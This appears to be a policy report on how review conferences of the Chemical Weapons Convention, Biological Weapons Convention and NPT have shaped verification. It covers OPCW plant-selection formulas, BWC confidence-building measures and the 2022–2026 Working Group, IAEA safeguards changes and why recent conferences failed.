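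The inspected state chose between "open" and "blind" modes of analysis. Open mode allowed inspectors to compare an unclear result with databases other than the OPCW's own, which made it easier to identify a compound, while blind mode did not. The Secretariat saw clear advantages in the open mode. Delegates at the 2008 review conference welcomed the Director-General's report on the trial and encouraged the Council to discuss it further, but they did not choose a mode. The Secretariat also discussed future sampling directly with the governments concerned. Scoop's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2008), a leaked American cable, contains instructions for one such discussion that October.

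Proposals can become weaker from one review conference to the next, as happened with notices about plants that stop declared work. Since 1997 the Conference had recommended that states tell the Secretariat when a plant stopped working with Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals. Delegates at the 2003 review conference asked the Council to consider making this compulsory. The 2008 final document, published by the OPCW, notes that the Council "had not yet taken up this issue". Delegates in 2008 asked the Secretariat to add a standard form for the voluntary notices to its handbook, rather than repeating the request or deciding the matter themselves.

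The 2003 conference got a much faster response when it asked for a plan to persuade more countries to join. The Council adopted one on 24 October 2003, less than six months later. The number of countries outside the convention fell from about 40 to 12 by 2008, and the Secretariat credited the plan with the increase in membership. But existing members already agreed on that aim, and the plan did not expose their plants to more inspection.

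The third review conference adopted its final document in April 2013. Ahmet Üzümcü, the Director-General, later wrote in an OPCW magazine that the Secretariat was starting to identify "practical steps" to carry it out. As in 2003 and 2008, much of the work of making changes based on the text came after the conference.

### Choosing which plants to inspect

The longest-running of these issues was how to choose which "other chemical production facilities" to inspect. By the end of 2007, states had declared more than 4,560 inspectable facilities of this kind, and inspectors had visited 521 of them, about 11%. Because inspectors visit so few, what the inspections can achieve depends largely on how the plants are chosen.

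Paragraph 11 of Part IX requires the Secretariat to choose plant sites at random, weighted by three factors: a fair geographical spread, the information the Secretariat has about each site, and proposals from member states. No one could use the third factor until the Conference decided on what basis states would make their proposals, for example by region. Paragraph 25 required that decision in the third year after the convention entered into force, just before the inspections were due to begin. The Conference missed the deadline, so in 2000 the Secretariat introduced a formula that used only the first two factors.

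**The old formula** gave every state with declared plants the same chance of an inspection, however many plants it had. States with few plants therefore received far more than their share of inspections. A state's only plant was, on average, a hundred times as likely to be inspected as any one plant in a state with a hundred. The Secretariat also had little information, and some of it was out of date. Inspectors sometimes arrived at plants that had little relevance to the convention or were not open to inspection.

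The 2003 conference asked for early agreement on the missing factor. The following February the OPCW held a workshop on choosing sites, described in the US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004). By 2007, American diplomats had given up on the talks. The US Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2007), a leaked cable, describes three years of fruitless consultations that had shown "diplomats are hopeless at mathematics". The United States had therefore asked the Director-General to have the Secretariat change the method on its own.

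The Director-General announced a new formula on 25 May 2007. According to the cable, almost all delegations supported the change. The cable is a partisan account, written to persuade Washington that formal talks mainly gave Iran chances to obstruct the OPCW, but the Council's reaction is consistent with this claim. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2008), the Council took note of the new formula in September 2007 and expressed appreciation for the initiative. It also called the formula an interim measure, asked for talks to resume and requested a report after the first year.

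**The new formula.** The Secretariat began using this on 1 January 2008. It first gives each state two scores:

- The geographical score is one plus half the square root of the state's number of plant sites.
- The technical score is one plus half the square root of the combined relevance ratings of those sites.

The Secretariat calculates the state's share of all points awarded for each score. The state's chance of selection in one draw is the average of the two shares. Within the state, each site gets an equal part of the geographical share, while sites with higher relevance ratings get more of the technical share.

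A state with one plant site gets 1.5 geographical points, one with 100 sites gets 6, and one with 1,000 gets about 17. Larger chemical industries therefore receive more inspections, but not in proportion to their size. On the geographical half of the calculation, a lone site is still 25 times as likely to be chosen as one of a hundred in another state, a large improvement on 100 times.

The Director-General could act alone because the treaty makes the Secretariat responsible for selecting sites, and the first two factors are within its authority. The Conference decides the third on the Council's advice, so the Director-General could improve the method but not complete it. The Director-General also could not change the limits on inspections, because they are in the annex itself. No site can receive more than two of these inspections a year. A state's yearly total, including inspections of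 Schedule 3 plants, cannot exceed three plus 5% of its declared sites of both kinds, or 20, whichever is lower. A state with 1,000 such sites can therefore have at most 20 of them, or 2%, inspected in a year.

Delegates to the 2008 review conference met in April, three months after the new formula took effect. They could have settled the third factor there, but they only repeated the Council's request for early talks. They also noted that inspections should focus on more relevant plants, and asked the Director-General to examine ways to do this without requiring states to declare more.

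That condition ruled out the more specific data the Director-General wanted from states. In the review he had sent delegates a week before the conference, he wrote that such data would let inspectors concentrate on more relevant plants. The delegates supported concentrating on those plants, but without the additional data.

**The 2012 revision.** The Director-General reported on the formula's performance in February 2009 (US State Department, *CWC*, 2009). In 2010 the Council twice recognised the need to focus on the most relevant sites, and it later appointed two ambassadors to lead new talks. In June 2011 the ambassadors recommended changes that required no extra information from states. The Director-General adopted the changes that September in *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (OPCW, 2011), and they applied from January 2012.

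The Secretariat now sorts each state's uninspected sites into three equal groups by relevance. It assigns 85% of first-time inspections to the most relevant group, 10% to the middle group and 5% to the least relevant. Because the lower groups remain in the draw, no operator can count on avoiding inspection.

A site's relevance rating depends on how many plants it has, how much it produces, what it makes, whether any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, and how recently inspectors visited. The Secretariat changed how it rated different types of product based on its inspectors' experience. It expected 54% of inspections to go to sites rated 100 or more, and 16% to sites rated below 10.

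This revision is the best evidence that a CWC review conference influenced an inspection method. The Director-General cited the 2008 conference's words on relevance as part of the background to the revision, and the new method met the conference's condition about declarations. But the Council had to take up the same aim in 2010 before the method changed, and the first inspections under the revised method came nearly four years after the conference.

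The revised method was still "interim", because states had not agreed on the third factor. It also did not make inspections more frequent, because the Conference sets their number in the yearly budget. The 2011 budget provided for 127. At that rate, inspectors would need about 36 years to visit every plant on the 2007 list once. In December 2022, nearly twenty years after the first review conference asked for a better method, France was still proposing improvements.

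### Changes made outside the review conferences

Member states made their largest recent changes to the OPCW's work in 2018 and 2019, at other meetings.

The first gave the OPCW the task of identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its fact-finding mission there could establish whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but not who was responsible. A joint body with the United Nations had identified those responsible until late 2017, when Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate in the Security Council. Britain and other states then called a special session of the OPCW's Conference, which any member can do with the support of a third of the membership. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the Secretariat identify the perpetrators, more than the two-thirds majority required.

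The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to do the work. By May 2023 the team had published three reports on five cases, according to CBW Events. In each report, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons.

Member states could legally have made this decision at a review conference, but they customarily decide by consensus there, so Russia and Syria could have blocked it. Voting did not end the opposition, however. Syria called the team illegal, and states that had opposed the decision went on to oppose its funding, which led to further votes on the budget at yearly sessions.

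The second change added Novichok-type nerve agents to Schedule 1. The yearly Conference approved it without a vote in November 2019, using the faster procedure for technical changes. The convention already banned these agents as weapons, as it does any toxic chemical intended for that purpose. Once they were listed, states also had to declare facilities making them and open those facilities to regular inspection.

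Delegates to the 2003 review conference noted that science was advancing rapidly and asked the Council to assess whether new chemicals belonged on the schedules. But states did not add any until 2019, after the attempt to kill Sergei Skripal drew attention to chemicals the schedules had left out.

Member states had used the same route before, also outside review conferences. In October 1999, before any review conference had met, they added a paragraph on Schedule 1 chemicals to the Verification Annex (OPCW, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The American ambassador Javits reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* that in October 2004 the Council unanimously recommended a change that would let Libya ask to convert a former weapons plant at Rabta to peaceful use. Libya had attended the 2003 review conference only as an observer. When its case came up the following year, the Council could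 deal with it without waiting for the 2008 review.

### The 2023 draft and the 2028 conference

The fourth review conference, in November 2018, ended without an agreed final document because of disputes over chemical weapons use in Syria. The working group preparing for the fifth conference met 22 times between June 2022 and April 2023, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Chairperson of the Working Group* (2023). Its chair circulated a first text on 1 February, recorded states' suggestions in a version dated 24 February, and distributed the draft for the conference on 17 April.

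Governments submitted several papers on inspections, including France's paper on choosing plants. Germany wrote with Canada, France, the Netherlands and Britain on industry verification, and China submitted its own position on this. India wrote about adapting verification to new challenges, and Finland and Britain proposed promoting chemical forensics. Australia described its experience of sequential inspections, in which a team visits more than one site on the same trip. The Secretariat had told the 2008 conference that wider acceptance of this practice would make inspections more efficient, so at least two of the topics were well over a decade old.

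The continuing dispute over Syria, not inspections, prevented agreement at the 2023 conference. Zabalgoitia Trejo (2023) told delegates in *Report by the Chairperson of the Committee of the Whole* that negotiators had agreed language on almost all the paragraphs in several groups of issues, including industry verification. But the conference adopted no substantive document, so the agreed paragraphs on inspections were not adopted.

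The failure to adopt a text in 2023 probably delayed changes to inspections more than it prevented them. A text like those of 2003 and 2008 would have asked the Council and the Secretariat to do further work, which both could do without one. CBW Events suggested that member states could base specific decisions at a later yearly Conference on the areas of agreement.

The sixth review conference is due in 2028. The yearly Conference set the dates for the fifth in December 2021, about seventeen months ahead, and the working group first met the following June. On the same timetable, member states would set the dates for the sixth in late 2026, and a new working group would begin meeting in mid-2027.

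## What have BWC reviews achieved without an inspection system?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors of its own and no outside agency to inspect for it. Its only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, a United Nations office in Geneva that the parties fund. The 2022 review conference enlarged the unit from three people to four, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit collects reports and organises meetings for 189 parties, but it cannot investigate any of them. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. If the parties want anything closer to verification, they have to create it themselves, and they have mainly tried to do so through review conferences.

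| Review conference | Yearly reports | Other ways to check compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Created four information exchanges | Agreed on consultative meetings to resolve doubts |
| 1991 | Amended three exchanges and added three | Set deadlines for those meetings; ordered an expert study of verification |
| 1996 | No change | Backed negotiations on a binding protocol |
| 2001–02 | No decision | Adopted no declaration, after the protocol talks had collapsed |
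| 2006 | Introduced electronic filing and reminders, but kept the forms | No new talks on verification |
| 2011 | Revised the forms and dropped one exchange | No new talks on verification |
| 2016 | No change | No new talks on verification |
| 2022 | Referred the subject to a Working Group | Referred the subject to the same group |

### Yearly reports

The September 1986 review conference agreed the first confidence-building measures, four kinds of information that governments exchange in yearly reports. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), experts from 39 states decided the following spring which laboratories to include and what counted as an unusual outbreak, and set a yearly deadline of 15 April. The first reports were due by 15 October 1987, thirteen months after the conference. The parties could probably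 move this fast because they were committing to little. Each government decides what to write, and no inspector visits to check it.

The 1991 conference asked governments for more sensitive information. They were to describe their past programmes, current biological defence work, laws, and vaccine plants, which can grow microbes in large quantities. To encourage more governments to take part, the parties also added a form for those with nothing new to declare.

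Later conferences changed much less. The parties did not change the reports in 1996, possibly because the protocol negotiators were already considering them. In 2006 several governments proposed new forms, but the parties agreed only on procedures, such as a reminder three months before the deadline. In 2011 they simplified the forms and dropped the exchange on contacts between scientists. At an August 2025 meeting transcribed by the United Nations (2025), the support unit's chief told delegates that the current system was "pretty much set out way back in 1991". Most of the questions therefore predate 1995, when scientists published the first complete genome sequence of a bacterium.

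Participation has risen a good deal in recent years. A record 113 parties, about 60% of the total, reported in 2024, and 108 had already done so by 12 September 2025. The number of parties that had never reported fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The support unit may be responsible for much of this improvement. Since 2022 it has run 55 training events for 1,888 people, and in March 2024 it opened a new online system funded by voluntary contributions from governments. The 2006 conference gave the unit the task of promoting participation, but the recent increase came from work between conferences, and the parties had not changed the reporting forms since 2011.

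It is less clear that anyone uses the reports. About 65% of those submitted in 2025 were open only to other governments. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit surveyed about 60 officials who serve as national contact points for the convention. Only 7% said they regularly read other countries' reports, while 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. The unit's chief warned that the sample might not be representative, and other officials may read the reports even if the contact points do not. But Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, also point to a lack of analysis and doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

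The chief also told delegates that the reports are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed to assess compliance. A government with a secret weapons programme could submit its reports on time every year. Discussing the reports collectively might expose gaps and contradictions, and 77% of those surveyed saw value in doing so.

### The expert study

The 1991 conference also started the only sustained attempt to give the convention an inspection system. The parties did not yet agree that they wanted one, so they limited the VEREX experts to technical questions and postponed the political decision. The experts' mandate was to judge each verification method on criteria that included how much information it would provide, whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and how it would affect commercial secrets.

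The experts met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) concluded that none of the 21 measures they examined could show by itself whether a state was making biological weapons. Several could not distinguish permitted from prohibited activity, a basic difficulty with microbes and equipment that also have medical uses. The experts then looked at five combinations of measures, including one that would use satellites and visual inspections to check the declarations and information states shared. Some combinations could provide better information than the same measures used separately, but combining measures could also add to their limitations. Many measures would require an agreed list of biological agents and quantities, which the experts thought would be difficult to draw up.

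The Netherlands and Canada held a trial inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain held one at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three reported that giving inspectors access had not compromised commercial secrets, which is evidence against a common objection to inspections. But the hosts were volunteers, and inspectors at the site of an unwilling government might get less access and cause more alarm.

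Although the BWC runs on consensus, its Third Review Conference decided that all parties would receive the experts' report and that a special conference would meet to consider it if a majority asked. This meant that a few opponents could not keep the report off the agenda, and supporters did not have to wait for the next review conference in 1996. The special conference met in September 1994, a year after the experts had finished. The BWC Special Conference's *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (1994) described it as the first opportunity to "integrate political considerations" with the technical findings.

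### The protocol talks

The special conference gave the group that negotiated the protocol a demanding mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reprint. The measures were to cover all relevant facilities and activities, be reliable and cost-effective, and not discriminate between states. They were also to be as unintrusive as possible, which was hard to reconcile with reliability because the experts had found that many methods could not distinguish medical work from weapons work.

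At the 1996 review conference, the parties backed the negotiations and recognised in their *Final Document* that effective verification could reinforce the convention. In 2001, after the chair proposed a compromise text, the United States said it could not agree to anything the group might produce. Because the group worked by consensus, this ended the talks, although some delegates wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025).

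Even without the American objection, the parties might not have agreed on a text. Several non-aligned states had rejected the way the chair put the compromise together, as Richard Guthrie recalls in CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023).

The collapse affected the review conference that opened in November 2001. On the morning of 7 December, the last scheduled day, the chair of the drafting committee released a draft declaration, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Draft Final Declaration* (2002) reproduces. The parties suspended the conference instead of adopting the draft. When they resumed in November 2002, they again adopted no declaration, so the dispute over inspections also prevented decisions about the yearly reports, which were much less controversial.

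### The 2022 conference and its Working Group

The parties did not seriously return to verification until the ninth review conference, in November and December 2022. Russia had invaded Ukraine that year and made allegations about American-funded laboratories there, which left the parties badly divided over the treaty's articles on consultations and complaints. On the last day, the conference's president, Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, announced that the parties had dropped both the opening political declaration and the article-by-article review of the treaty because they could not agree on the contents.

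The parties did agree in the final document that the new Working Group should develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". They gave it 15 days of meetings a year from 2023 to 2026 and urged it to finish before the end of 2025. They also wanted two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to promote peaceful cooperation, but could not agree on how these would work, so they asked the group to decide. Guthrie welcomed the decision to put compliance back on the agenda. But he asked whether the disagreements that had stopped the conference from settling these matters would reappear in the group, which also needed consensus.

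They did reappear. The group did not discuss verification until its third session, in December 2023. It changed chairs in August 2024, when the Brazilian diplomat who had led it took another post. His successor, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, circulated a full set of draft recommendations only in July 2025. The December 2025 session was meant to adopt the final report, but time ran out when delegates had just reached page 21 of a 29-page draft.

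The group also lost some expertise because it moved slowly. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works in other settings. Guthrie estimated in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of the people in the room had been through that preparation. The other diplomats who had been trained had moved to new postings.

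### What 93.5 per cent agreement means

Meyer's staff mark the draft report in colours. Green text was agreed in a formal meeting, yellow text was agreed only in informal consultations, and unmarked text is still in dispute. Green and yellow text together rose from about 60% to 75% of the draft during one week in February 2026. By the end of the August session they reached 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

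Even the green text is provisional. Delegates accept it *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later agree to the whole document. If they do not, no government has to keep to what it accepted. Yellow text is less settled. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Meyer tried to turn the yellow paragraphs green on the first day of the August session, but a delegation objected to the first one and more objections followed. Meyer asked why governments sent people to informal consultations if they could not agree to the same words in the formal meeting.

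Every word also counts equally toward the percentage, regardless of its importance. To make progress elsewhere, Meyer had set aside three of the hardest subjects: whether the new bodies must act by consensus, what powers the yearly Meeting of States Parties should have, and economic sanctions. Delegates could agree on almost every paragraph about the new bodies without settling whether one government could block them from acting.

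In August, delegates made some progress on the sanctions dispute by recalling what earlier review conferences had said about trade restrictions. They also agreed on the paragraphs about yearly reports, balancing proposals to change the reports against proposals for voluntary measures. But some governments still see voluntary measures as a distraction from formal verification, while others see them as a way to test ideas for it, CBW Events reported in 2025.

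The draft would set up another open-ended working group on verification. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on most of the topics it would discuss, partly by borrowing language from the convention's first article. They still disagreed on whether all verification measures must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. The United States had raised questions about the words "legally-binding" on the first day of the session, while India wanted any arrangements to apply equally to all parties. Even if the parties adopt the draft, they will not have agreed on any method of inspection.

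### How often should scientists report?

The most developed part of the draft would create a science and technology advisory mechanism to tell the parties when new techniques create risks or offer better methods. It would have a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 members, who would serve as independent experts rather than government representatives. It could also set up temporary groups on particular subjects.

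Some delegates wanted the mechanism to report every year so that the parties could consider its findings promptly, perhaps at their yearly meeting. Others wanted the review conference, held every five years, to consider any reports. The dispute was partly about the yearly meeting's powers. If that meeting received scientific advice, it might start to act on it, and governments were already arguing over whether the yearly meeting could make substantive decisions to keep the convention up to date or whether only a review conference could.

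On 19 August 2026 the delegates settled on a compromise. The Review Group would report to the parties every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation of five years' reports. Governments would get information much sooner this way. If a new technique made it easier to build a dangerous virus, and it appeared in the year after a conference, governments could read about it within months rather than four years later.

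But the compromise does not say who would act on a yearly report. The obvious place to discuss one is the yearly meeting, which has barely functioned since 2022. Russia objected to the arrangements for observers, so the parties could not adopt rules of procedure, and without rules they could not discuss anything of substance. Up to December 2025, they had used the meetings for little more than authorising the following year's schedule.

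The mechanism's survival would also depend on the five-yearly review conferences. According to a UN transcript, Meyer read out a paragraph in August under which each conference would examine the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate. If the conference decided by consensus, as usual, a single party could block renewal.

The wording of reporting intervals can cause confusion. In 2011 and 2016 the parties encouraged each other to report on peaceful cooperation "at least biannually", which in English can mean twice a year or every two years. During the August talks, delegates compared the six official language versions and found that the five non-English versions meant every two years.

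### The risk of waiting until 2032

Meyer opened the August session by warning that the group might need to find ways for the 2027 review conference to put parts of the group's report into effect immediately. Otherwise, he said, the conference might only start a process, and nothing could take effect until the next conference in 2032.

The science mechanism shows how this could happen. Under an arrangement that gained support in February, the mechanism's chair would compile a list of members from governments' nominations, and a review conference would approve the list. But only a review conference can create the mechanism, so there would be no chair to compile a list before the 2027 conference, and that conference would have no members to approve. Guthrie argued in CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) that there was a strong case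 for a one-off arrangement to get the mechanism started. Without one, the mechanism, which many parties already wanted in 2022, might not begin work until 2032.

The Working Group had still not adopted the report when its tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance. The session was due to end on 11 December, and the parties were to set the dates of the 2027 review conference at their yearly meeting the following week.

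If the group adopts a report, the parties can consider it in 2027, or earlier at a special conference. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks if the group does not adopt one. Some delegates have already asked whether to work through a different treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

### Keeping the subject alive, or standing in for a system?

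Bencini made the best case for the reviews in August, when he said that the 2022 conference had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock" by putting verification back on the agenda. The parties could not agree on a review of the treaty, but they did agree to discuss how to check compliance with it. Earlier work could also still help anyone drafting compliance measures. Guthrie points to papers from the 1990s in which South African negotiators considered how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

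He also credits the convention with a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. That supports the ban, which has been in force since 1975, but it is hard to tell how much the reviews have added to its effect.

The case against the reviews is that they have done very little to revise verification methods, while letting governments appear to be working on verification without accepting any. Since 1986 they have produced one working system, the yearly reports, which nobody checks and few of the surveyed officials regularly read. Two decades after the protocol talks collapsed, a new group spent four years on a draft that would set up another group.

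The protocol failed because the United States refused it and other governments disliked the compromise on offer. Neither objection had much to do with meeting every five years, so the failure does not show that the parties would have built an inspection system without reviews. The consensus rule did more damage than the reviews, because it let one government end negotiations that others wanted to continue. The other governments could have drafted a protocol for themselves, but inspections that left out the United States would have missed one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

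The five-year interval matters more when governments do agree, since a decision that misses one conference may have to wait for the next. It also makes existing arrangements fragile. Other treaties' standing bodies can continue their routine work after a failed review, but the mandate of the BWC's four-person support unit runs only until 2027, and the parties will have to agree at that year's conference to renew it.

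## Why do review conferences fail, and does verification stop when they do?

NPT parties have left six of their eleven review conferences without any agreement of substance, and CWC parties have left two of five.

| Conference | What the parties adopted | Main obstacle to a full text |
|---|---|---|
| NPT 1975 | Final declaration, with reservations attached | None |
| NPT 1980 | No declaration | Disarmament |
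| NPT 1985 | Final declaration that records a disagreement | None |
| NPT 1990 | No declaration | A ban on nuclear tests |
| NPT 1995 | Three decisions and a resolution, but no review | Disarmament |
| NPT 2000 | Full final document | None |
| NPT 2005 | Nothing of substance | Disarmament or non-proliferation first; status of earlier promises |
| NPT 2010 | Action plan; the review was only noted | None for the action plan |
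| NPT 2015 | Procedural report | A Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| NPT 2022 | Nothing of substance | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| NPT 2026 | Nothing of substance | Iran |
| CWC 2003, 2008, 2013 | Final documents | None |
| CWC 2018 | No agreed document; the chair issued a report | Syria |
| CWC 2023 | Procedural report | Syria |

Sources classify the 1995 conference differently. UNODA lists it among the conferences without a final declaration, because the parties could not agree on a review of how the treaty had worked. Reaching Critical Will lists it among the successes. Human Rights Now's *Report on The Tenth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2022) seems to do the same, since it counts five final documents from the first ten conferences. The 1995 record is officially titled "Final Document", according to a list kept by the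 Federation of American Scientists (FAS), although its first part covers only the organisation of the meeting, the decisions and the resolution. The table treats 1995 as an agreement without a review. On that basis, NPT parties have agreed on something of substance five times and on a final declaration four times.

### The disputes behind the recent failures

None of the five failures since 2015 began with a dispute over how inspectors should work. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

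The 2026 dispute over safeguards was about one country's compliance. On the first day, the United States objected to Iran's nomination as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. American delegates then insisted that the final document criticise Iran by name. Iran refused, and complained that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had dropped earlier language condemning American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. By the last day, the president had reduced the subject to one paragraph, in brackets to show that it was unsettled. It ended with the statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

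Viet, who said he wanted to remain neutral, never put the draft forward for adoption. Hassan Elbahtimy, a scholar of nuclear policy who followed the final day in New York, explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that doing so would have forced any opponents to object in public. Because Viet didn't, nobody formally blocked the text, and we can't be sure who would have. Viet called the Iran wording "a very important reason" for the failure but said that other sections had also caused difficulties. Elbahtimy thinks those sections could also have made the draft fail.

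The CWC review conferences of 2018 and 2023 both failed over Syria's use of chemical weapons. In 2018, Syria opposed any reference to the findings of the joint OPCW-UN investigation, according to *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018). Britain blamed the failure on a very small minority of states that had used chemical weapons or defended their use. Russia's ambassador told the state news agency TASS that Western countries had "killed" the draft by proposing unacceptable wording at the last moment. In 2023, Russia and Syria rejected any mention of Syrian chemical attacks, according to *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023).

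The chair of the 2023 conference instead blamed a lack of time. The parties had allowed five working days, compared with eight in 2018 and ten in 2013. In *The Pursuit of Consensus*, Albalawi and Burck (2023) doubt that more days would have helped, because in 2022 BWC parties met for three weeks and NPT parties for four, and neither group agreed on a review of its treaty. In CBW Events' *The closing of the Fifth Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Richard Guthrie suggests that stopping the talks a day early did some good, because further argument could have hardened positions.

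### How one dispute sinks the whole text

The 2018 CWC conference worked on the principle that "nothing was agreed until everything was agreed", according to the OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). A government that objects to one paragraph can therefore hold up all the others.

The risk of failure grows with the number of subjects a document covers. If it covered ten, and each had an independent 95% chance of agreement, the whole document would have about a 60% chance. In practice the chances vary widely between subjects, and a single one, such as Syria, can bring the overall chance close to zero.

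When a review conference fails to agree on a text, verification proposals that had little to do with the dispute can fail with it. The chair's 2018 report includes paragraphs on setting up a network of laboratories to analyse toxins, and on testing whether laboratories can identify chemicals that are not on the convention's schedules, which an investigation could otherwise miss because they match no listed chemical. Other paragraphs call for a larger reference database for chemical analysis. The dispute that delegates described in public was about Syria, yet the chair could publish these proposals only on his own authority. According to the Acronym Institute, something similar happened to the NPT in 1995, when the parties agreed on safeguards and several other subjects but could not adopt a final declaration because they were deadlocked over disarmament.

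Governments keep using packages because they allow trades. In 1995 the nuclear-weapon states badly wanted to extend the NPT indefinitely. *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how other states used this as leverage to obtain the resolution on the Middle East. They would have lost that leverage if the parties could have adopted the extension first and discussed the rest later. A government with little interest in inspections may likewise accept a paragraph on them in return for one on technical aid.

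After the 2026 package failed, states could not agree to adopt part of it on its own. On the last day, the United States proposed adopting seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, but Russia rejected it and China called it a "selective approach", according to the United Nations.

Viet had tried to save the package by making it smaller. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *One Day To Go* that one revision cut it from 93 operative paragraphs to 45. In the last round Viet also dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. That upset Japan, South Korea and some European states. Cutting a paragraph to meet one government's objection can leave another with less reason to support the document. Elbahtimy found that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether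 the draft passed.

### What the IAEA and the OPCW went on changing

The IAEA has revised its methods after failed NPT conferences as well as successful ones. In 2005, for example, it narrowed the small quantities exemption after that year's conference failed. The Director General had reported on the exemption's limitations on 13 May, while the conference was still in session. In September the Board required states with little nuclear material to report all of it, provide early design information on any planned nuclear facility, and accept inspections again, according to the IAEA (2005).

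The IAEA's Board could change the standard text, but each state still had to accept it. By mid-2025, 86 states had the new terms and 13 still had the old ones. The IAEA had stopped drawing conclusions about whether those 13 were complying.

A more technical revision ran from 2019 to 2024, a period in which NPT parties adopted nothing of substance. IAEA staff wanted to make the State-level approach more consistent from one country to the next. IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) sets out the method:

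1. Staff work out the routes by which a country could obtain material for a weapon, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a hidden one.
2. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
3. They set higher detection goals for routes that are short or involve sensitive material, such as highly enriched uranium.
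4. They choose inspections and other checks to meet those goals, and decide how often to carry them out.

To estimate times consistently, the staff needed a standard model of a hidden plant. Experts from 13 countries helped define it, including Russia, the United States, Britain and Germany, which were on opposite sides at the 2022 conference. By June 2025 the staff had applied the method to 45 countries, and the expected number of visits had stayed the same or fallen in almost all of them. The revision did not change any state's legal obligations, so the IAEA could adopt it as an internal procedure after informal talks with 25 Board members and other interested states.

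In the year to June 2025, the IAEA also approved new procedures for individual sites. At reactors in the United Arab Emirates, for instance, equipment can now routinely send monitoring data to inspectors remotely.

The OPCW also continued to revise and carry out verification after its review conferences failed in 2018 and 2023. A proposal to add Novichok-type nerve agents to Schedule 1 was made five weeks before the 2018 conference opened, and member states approved it at their yearly Conference in November 2019. Delegates failed to agree on a budget the same day, according to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The chair's unadopted 2018 text called for turning the OPCW's laboratory into a larger chemistry and technology centre, which the OPCW opened before the 2023 conference. In July 2023, two months after that conference failed,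 the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons under OPCW verification.

The failure of the 2023 conference still left some questions unsettled. Some states want the new centre to concentrate on training and cooperation, while others want it to do forensic work. Albalawi and Burck think an agreed document could have settled which should come first. They also point to a backlog of routine inspections and a growing number of chemical plants for inspectors to cover. The conference might have given direction on both.

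The OPCW can keep operating day to day after a failed review because its yearly Conference takes most of the key decisions, including the budget, as Guthrie explained in CBW Events' *The sixth day* (2018). The BWC has no yearly conference with that power, so when its 2001–02 review conference failed, any change to the yearly reports had to wait until 2006. In 2022, BWC parties avoided a similar delay by separating the decisions they needed, such as extending the support unit, from the review they could not agree on.

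Standing bodies can also decide disputes that stop a review conference. Less than four months after NPT parties failed to agree on a paragraph about Iran, the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. But the vote did not get inspectors into the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran had suspended cooperation after the attacks of June 2025, and has since allowed only occasional visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr reactor. Verification in Iran has therefore partly stopped because of a war and Iran's refusal of access, not because the review conference failed.

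### Does repeated failure weaken the inspectors?

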